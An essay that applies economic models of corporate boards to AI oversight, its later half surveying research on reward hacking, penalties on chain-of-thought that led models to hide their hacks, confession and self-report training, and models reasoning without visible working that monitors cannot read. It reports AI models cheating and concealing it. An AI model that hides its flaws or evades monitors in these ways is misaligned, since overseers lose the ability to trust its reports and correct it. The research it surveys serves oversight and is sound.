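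More countries now let companies choose between the two board structures. According to *Elective corporate governance*, many provide a separate legal template for each, and some add a hybrid. Gelter and Siems (2026), in *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe*, study 147,000 firms and note that little research yet explains companies' choices.

There is little evidence about what German supervisory boards are told. Adams and Ferreira quote a 1997 chapter by Thomas Clarke and Richard Bostock, who wrote that in many German companies the flow of information from managers to supervisors is "sparse". Clarke and Bostock regard this as a fault. Adams and Ferreira reply that it may sometimes be the best arrangement, because forcing more information through to the monitors could make the executive less candid with the advisers. This argument holds only if executives are more open with their management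 boards than they would be with a unitary board, which Clarke and Bostock's general description does not establish. Nor does it show that the separation caused the sparse flow, since executives facing a strict unitary board might say just as little.

### Independent audit committees

A company with one board can still assign monitoring and advice to different directors. Adams and Ferreira suggest that the audit committee resembles a supervisory board. If so, it should be fully independent, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, and its members should not advise management.

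Adams and Ferreira use this argument to question another part of the Act, which makes companies disclose whether the audit committee includes a financial expert. Mark DeFond and two colleagues found that share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to the committee, but not when they appointed other financial experts. Adams and Ferreira say this is consistent with their argument. The chief executive might consult a former investment banker on the committee about deals, which would give the committee an advisory role again. But accounting experts may simply be better at checking accounts, which would explain the result even if candor played no part.

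The comparison with a supervisory board is weak in that audit committee members also attend the full board, so the same people hear the chief executive's plans and judge the results. In the model's terms, the chance of a leak is close to 100%. The committee can still monitor the accounts without the chief executive's candor, because it gets information from the outside auditors and the company's records. It has no such source for the chief executive's doubts about a strategy. Adams and colleagues' evidence on directors' share purchases suggests that moving more work into independent committees can leave outside directors knowing less.

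### Directors who only advise

Faleye and colleagues propose that some independent directors do little monitoring. In a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post on their research, they define an advisory director as an independent director who sits on none of the three principal monitoring committees and, if the company has advisory committees, on at least one of them. They expect such a director to be a friendly sounding board for strategic proposals.

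In a chapter on monitoring and advice, Ismail Lahlou found more innovation and better acquisitions at companies with at least one independent director who mainly advised. Similarly, Faleye and colleagues linked directors with no seats on monitoring committees to higher company value. Again, it is hard to tell whether this is because such directors have more time to advise or because executives trust them more.

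Advisory directors may weaken the board's monitoring. *Do advisory directors increase discretionary accruals?* (2023), a study of listed Australian companies from 2001 to 2015, argues that they do, and that this reduces the quality of financial reports. Like Faleye and colleagues, it judges financial reporting by discretionary accruals, which are unexpected accounting adjustments.

An advisory director is also less separate from the monitors than a management board is, because he or she still votes on whether to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Suppose the food company's chief executive tells an advisory director that the snack maker's largest customer may leave, and the board votes on the purchase the next week. If the director tells the others, the chief executive will be more careful next time. If the director says nothing, he or she keeps the chief executive's trust but fails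 the rest of the board, who vote without knowing about the risk. A chief executive who foresees this conflict may not confide at all.

### Outside consultants

A company with one board can separate advice from monitoring most cleanly by hiring consultants. They have no vote and, as Adams and Ferreira note, play no part in evaluating the managers they advise. The chief executive could tell a consulting firm about the snack maker's problems without any risk that the firm would block the deal.

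Adams and Ferreira's case for a unitary board implies one shortcoming of consultants, though they do not compare consultants with directors. A unitary board can use what it learns as an adviser to monitor better, whereas what a consultant learns improves only the chief executive's decision. If the consultant's advice is good enough, the chief executive also has less reason to approach the board. In Ferreira and Li's model, an AI adviser has this effect, which leads shareholders to choose a friendlier board.

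Ferreira and Li argue that human advisers have had less of this effect than AI because consulting AI is private and nearly free. The food company's chief executive would have to pay a consulting firm and explain the business to its staff, and the directors might ask to see the report. Consultants may therefore be useful for a large acquisition but not for the weekly uncertainties that a chief executive might mention to a trusted director over the telephone.

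*Strengthening corporate governance through board‐level consultants* proposes that consultants report directly to the board and help it evaluate the chief executive. Boards could instead appoint directors who have the knowledge the board lacks. Passador (2024), in *How Board Consultants Can Affect Corporate Governance and the Business Judgment Rule*, argues that the choice between consultants and new directors affects the board's accountability and its protection under the business judgment rule, by which courts generally do not second-guess decisions that directors made carefully and in good faith.

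In the model, an independent source of this kind is worth much more to a supervisory board than to a friendly unitary one. Suppose consultants cut c from 0.5 to 0.25. A friendly unitary board gains nothing, because the chief executive already tells it what it needs to know. The supervisory board's monitoring rises from 50% to 75% of the ideal, and the level of b above which shareholders prefer two boards falls from 8.5 to 5.7. A company that separates its advisers from its monitors therefore has more reason to pay for the monitors' own sources, because the monitors can't rely on the chief executive for information.

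## Whether strict evaluation makes AI systems disclose less

An AI system can be in the chief executive's position. Companies increasingly use AI systems as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, and someone has to approve what the agents do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly have one AI system review another's actions to block harmful ones. The agent is the proposer and the reviewing system is the approver. The approver can also be a person, or a program that scores the proposer's work during training.

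Suppose the food company has one AI system, the proposer, write a program that forecasts demand for its snacks, and a second, the approver, decide whether the program is good enough to use. The proposer finds no good way to forecast the weeks before Christmas, so it leaves them out. The approver tests the program only on an ordinary month, so the program passes unless the proposer's report mentions the gap. If the friendly board argument carries over to AI systems, the proposer is less likely to mention the gap to a strict approver than to a lenient one.

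### Which of the board model's conditions hold

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the executive has private information. An AI proposer does too, such as which methods failed and which checks it skipped. But a computer can record every command the proposer runs and every draft it writes, while no such record exists of a chief executive's doubts. If the approver reads these records and can interpret them, it can learn the proposer's private information more easily than a board can learn an executive's.

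The executive also gets private benefits from keeping control of the decision. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. The score corresponds to the executive's private benefits. After training, the system normally receives no more scores and loses nothing when the approver rejects its work, although training may have left it with a lasting tendency to seek approval.

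For strict evaluation to reduce disclosure, disclosure must also count against whoever makes it. If a single score covers both the program and the report, an honest report lowers the proposer's score, because an approver that reads about the missing weeks will probably reject the program. The developer writes that scoring rule and can change it. Shareholders have no such control over how directors use what executives tell them.

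The condition most likely to fail is that disclosure brings useful advice. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the executive risks disclosing information to the board because the directors' advice is useful. An approver that only accepts or rejects offers no advice, like the supervisory board in a two-tier structure, to which the executive volunteers very little however friendly it is. On this reasoning, a proposer would disclose almost as little to a lenient approver that gives no advice as to a strict one. If the approver returned the program with suggestions and let the proposer try again, the proposer would have something to gain from mentioning the missing weeks.

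### Silence without foresight

The executive in Adams and Ferreira's model withholds information after working out how the directors will use it. Training can make an AI system withhold information even if the system never considers how the approver will react. If attempts that mention a flaw score slightly lower than attempts that omit it, each round of training makes the system slightly less likely to mention flaws.

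Suppose a proposer mentions 90% of its flaws, so that the odds of a mention are 9 to 1, and each round of training cuts those odds by 1%. After 150 rounds the odds are about 2 to 1, and the proposer mentions two flaws in three. After 500 rounds it mentions about 6% of them, even though no step in the process resembles a decision to hide a flaw.

Because of this difference, a friendlier approver may not have the same effect as a friendly board. Shareholders who elect a friendly board affect the chief executive at once, because the executive expects lighter monitoring. A proposer trained to leave out its flaws will probably keep doing so for a lenient approver, because it learned the habit from past scores. If the food company makes its approver stricter after training, the proposer's reports should not change either, unless the company feeds the approver's verdicts back into training. A system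 that can reason about what people do with its reports may behave more like the executive, and this becomes more plausible as systems grow more capable.

Models can fail to disclose misconduct even when nobody has penalised an admission. Golechha, Black and Bloom, also of AISI, told language models about weaknesses in a coding exercise and asked them not to exploit them. The models learned to do so anyway during RL. In one run the researchers added a KL penalty, which lowers a model's score when its writing drifts from the original model's. That model's written reasoning no longer matched what it did. A model trained without the penalty also cheated, but its reasoning matched its actions. Possibly the original model seldom wrote about cheating, so openly discussing it counted as drift. Two runs are weak evidence for any explanation, but they suggest developers can make a system less candid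 by accident.

### Penalties on what a system writes

Before they answer, many AI systems write out a chain of thought (CoT), their reasoning in ordinary language. An approver who reads it is like a director who can hear the chief executive thinking aloud. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, describes the CoT as a rare but fragile opportunity for oversight and urges developers to consider how their training choices affect it.

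Google later gave an example of how a developer can damage it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

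Over the course of the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Features of its solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise measures the number of hacks accurately, then for every 100 hacks at the start the figures are roughly:

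| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Cheating rose by a quarter and unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled, but someone who judged the model by its choice of words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. The model still mentioned nearly two in three hacks at the end, so the approver had lost part of its information and could easily have misread the rest.

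Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because models can learn to hack during RL whether or not anyone penalises their reasoning. Dragan and Popa cited the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

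### Accidents with no measurable effect

Other developers have made similar mistakes with less visible results. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some graders could read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. It found no clear loss of monitorability, the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing. But it said that some effects are hard to measure and that it would expect monitorability to fall under enough grading pressure, so it still aims to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

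Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that evidence. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, read an early draft and discussed it with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had two main arguments:

- Graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could read the reasoning.
- A standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the measure unaffected.

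The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern about the accident. The remaining doubt is about training pressure too weak to measure. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a goal its developers would not want in just one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked it down only there, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point). Neither of OpenAI's arguments would rule out penalties this rare, yet the model might still learn from them to stop mentioning the goal.

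Training runs are so large that tiny effects could add up. The review roughly estimates an upper limit by assuming a run of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's verdicts, too few for OpenAI's comparison to detect, up to 1.5 billion tokens would be affected. OpenAI responded to the general worry with experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one did so in more attempts than the accident had affected in any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tested did not change substantially. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but noted that a rare admission of an unwanted goal may respond differently.

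Redwood's reviewer estimated around a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress such admissions. Even if it had, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful act in progress, but the developer would lose evidence about the kind of system it had built. A board has a similar problem when a chief executive's reports are adequate for judging each project but leave out whatever might show that someone else should have the job.

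Anthropic made the same kind of error on a larger scale. Graders could read the reasoning in 8% of the RL episodes for its models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time, and a separate, smaller error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

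The results from Google and OpenAI are compatible because the two companies' graders treated the reasoning differently. In Google's run, a penalty aimed at shortcuts acted directly on text that discussed shortcuts. OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning but seem to have mostly ignored it. Google's penalty worked like a director who votes against every executive who admits a doubt, while OpenAI's graders were more like a director who receives the executive's notes and doesn't read them.

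### Strict judgement of results

A developer can grade a model's work strictly without being strict about the model's report on that work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested strict grading of the work by deducting a fixed amount from a model's score whenever the researchers detected a hack. Larger deductions led to less hacking, even on tasks unlike those used in training. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. The models' real performance kept improving throughout training.

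In the same study, removing examples of hacking from the data a model learned from before RL kept hacking near zero. Telling the model to exploit the loophole during training, then withdrawing that instruction afterwards, also reduced hacking, but it preserved less of the model's legitimate performance than the deductions did.

These results count against the idea that strictness is harmful in general, though they measure how often models cheated, not how openly they reported it. The deductions also depended on reliably detecting when a model had hacked, which the researchers had designed the test to allow. An approver in ordinary use often can't detect this, and may learn of a flaw only because the proposer mentions it.

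Because of that dependence, judging results strictly can penalize proposers for admitting problems. If the food company's approver checks the Christmas weeks itself, it rejects the program whatever the report contains, so the proposer gains nothing by leaving out the gap. If the approver relies on the report, the same strict standard penalizes only proposers that mention the gap. The same is true in the board model, where a strict board does not threaten an executive whose mistakes it cannot see.

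Judging a model's final work strictly may also affect its reasoning indirectly. Redwood's review notes that researchers have seen RL on a model's outputs change its reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which could pass on whatever the older models had learned to leave out. The reviewer thinks either effect could matter more than the accidental grading did.

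A direct test of the friendly board argument would train similar proposers under approvers with different standards, let every approver read the proposer's report, and count the known flaws each proposer volunteered. None of these experiments did that. They support the narrower claim that penalising a system for what it writes can make it write less about its faults without removing them.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

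If the problem is that one score covers both the work and the report, the developer can score them separately. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2025 under the name Confessions. After the system gives its main answer, it writes a second text about how it behaved, and a grader scores that text only for honesty. According to *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026), the essential feature is that the reward for the confession is independent of the main answer, so a system that admits to a shortcut keeps whatever score the shortcut earned.

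The arithmetic shows why this could work and when it would fail. Suppose an accepted program earns 1 point and an honest report earns w points. A false report escapes detection, and still earns w, unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability d. Suppose also that the separation is imperfect, so that with probability λ (lambda) an admission costs the proposer the point for the program. The proposer expects

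- 1 + (1 − d)w from hiding the flaw,
- (1 − λ) + w from admitting it.

Admission scores higher than a false report if dw is greater than λ, where d is the share of false reports the grader catches, w is the reward for the report relative to the main reward, and λ is the share of admissions that damage the main score. With perfect separation, λ is zero, so admission scores higher as long as the grader catches any false reports. If the two rewards are equal and the grader catches 30% of false reports, admission scores higher only if fewer than 30% of admissions damage the main score. Doubling the reward for the report would raise that limit to 60%.

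Rewarding an AI system's reports separately resembles a two-tier board, which separates adviser from monitor by controlling who hears the information. With separate rewards, the same people can read everything, and the separation lies in how a report affects the score. This avoids the weak point of two-tier boards, which is that two groups must keep secrets from each other.

A developer can also make a more dependable promise than a board can. Directors are tempted to act on bad news regardless of what they promised. During training, a proposer responds mainly to how the developer has scored earlier admissions, so the developer only has to stick to its scoring rule.

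The separation has a drawback, as it does for boards. A system that takes a shortcut and admits it earns full marks for both the task and the disclosure, while one that attempts the task properly may fail. Suppose honest work succeeds 70% of the time. With w = 1, it earns 1.7 points on average, compared with 2 for a confessed shortcut. This training therefore reveals shortcuts without discouraging them, and the developer has to discourage them in some other way.

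The developer can recover part of that loss once the system is in use. The food company's approver can reject every program whose report admits a gap without making the proposer more secretive, because the proposer no longer learns from scores, whereas an executive would learn from the first rejection. This works until the developer uses those rejections to train the next version, which would link the two scores again.

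A confession can also reveal only what the system knows about its own work. If the proposer never noticed that its program fails before Christmas, an honest report will not mention it.

### Training systems to report themselves

Lee and colleagues relied on habit instead of reward, training AI agents to call an alarm tool whenever they did something covertly. To make the training examples, the researchers placed agents in 45 artificial settings and instructed them to pursue a hidden side task while completing the user's main task. A labeller that could see the full instructions identified each step that served the side task, and the researchers inserted an alarm call beside it. They trained each model on about 400 pairs of examples.

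They tested the agents in 15 other settings, which covered programming, running computer systems and office work. The main measure was the chance that an agent completed the hidden task without anyone detecting it:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The alarm almost never sounded when agents behaved properly. It outperformed a separate monitor of similar ability that read the agents' output, even though the researchers let that monitor flag 5% of innocent behaviour, which is more than most companies would accept. The monitor missed 38% to 46% of the cases that the alarm caught. The alarm was also more consistent across tasks, because an action can look innocent to an outside reviewer even when the agent's own instructions make its purpose plain. Lee and colleagues got the strongest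 protection by using the alarm and the monitor together.

Lee and colleagues also trained models to ignore hidden instructions. After this training, GPT-4.1 followed legitimate operator instructions only 4% of the time, down from 97%, because it had learned to ignore anything framed as a side task. The alarm did not have this effect, because it added a signal without otherwise changing the agent's behaviour. Similarly, a friendly board accepts that the chief executive will pursue some projects it dislikes in return for knowing about them.

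Most of these agents misbehaved because the researchers had told them to, which makes admitting it easier than it would be for a system with its own reasons to hide it. In a further test, an agent that had not been told to misbehave managed a company's inbox and discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, which is close to the fear of dismissal that Ferreira and Li study. The training still reduced undetected misbehaviour, and more training examples reduced it further.

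In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The models also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives under questioning. This method requires somebody to ask, whereas Lee and colleagues' agents report unprompted. Unprompted reporting would be more useful to a director who does not know what to ask about, but a direct question puts more pressure on a system that has not reported anything.

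Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the written reasoning itself for being informative, measured by mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. For example, if a system uses shortcuts in half of its tasks and never mentions one it has not taken, an approver starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether it took a shortcut on a given task. If the system mentions every shortcut, the reasoning removes the whole bit. If it mentions 88.8% of them, the share at the start of Google's run, the reasoning removes about 0.74 bits, and at the final share of 63.6% it removes about 0.43.

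Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents that changed how it reasoned. Monitorability improved in all three. Because the method needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, it does not teach the model what a monitor looks for. But it rewards agreement between reasoning and output, so it may do little about a flaw that appears in neither.

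### What the approver can check for itself

The friendly board argument depends on the board lacking sources of information besides the chief executive, but people who approve AI work often have several sources. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, so the system's own account is only one source among several. Directors have no full record of a chief executive's reasoning and actions over a year. In UK AISI's tests of hacking skills, by contrast, an AI monitor reads the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions and labels any attempt to break the rules of the exercise.

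An approver can also rerun the proposer's program on data the approver chooses. Rerunning tests that the proposer wrote proves little, just as evidence designed by a chief executive does. Better checks make hiding a flaw less beneficial, but they do not by themselves make admitting it worthwhile. Suppose the forecasting program has a flaw and the approver rejects any program it knows to be flawed. Under one arrangement, the proposer gets no second chance. Under another, a proposer that admits the flaw may revise the program, and half of the revisions succeed.

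| Approver's chance of finding the flaw alone | Program passes if the proposer is silent | Passes after admission, no revision | Passes after admission, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

If the proposer has no chance to revise, it always does better by staying silent about a flaw than by admitting it, although a diligent approver loses little from that silence. If the proposer can revise, it does better by admitting flaws once the approver finds more than half of them by itself. The approver can therefore be strict and still learn about flaws from the proposer, as long as it inspects the work and gives the proposer something in return for the information. An approver punishes silence when it finds a hidden flaw and rejects the program, whereas the directors in Adams and Ferreira's model never punish silence.

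UK AISI concluded in May 2026 that existing techniques for overseeing AI systems largely work well, but it identified more than twenty ways in which they could deteriorate. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published that December, reported that several of the properties the institute relies on were weakening. Taylor and colleagues add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

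Visible reasoning is one of the sources at risk. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for monitoring than looking only at its actions and outputs. Reading the reasoning is less useful if the model can solve the problem without writing anything down. According to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model it had tested managed problems that would take about six minutes.

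OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces changes in monitorability to several stages of development. Models reason better without writing when they are better at predicting text before any further training, and some changes to their internal design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. A model with either ability isn't necessarily hiding anything, and OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators. Still, it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

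The approver of a more capable system may therefore still have a complete log of its actions but a less informative account of its reasons. For the food company's forecasting program, the log would show that the proposer left out the Christmas weeks, and tests on December data would show the effect. A log helps less when the important information is a judgement, such as the proposer's low confidence in a forecast for a product nobody has sold before. No test can check that forecast until the sales figures arrive, so the approver depends on the proposer's report, much as directors depend on the chief executive's opinion of the snack maker.
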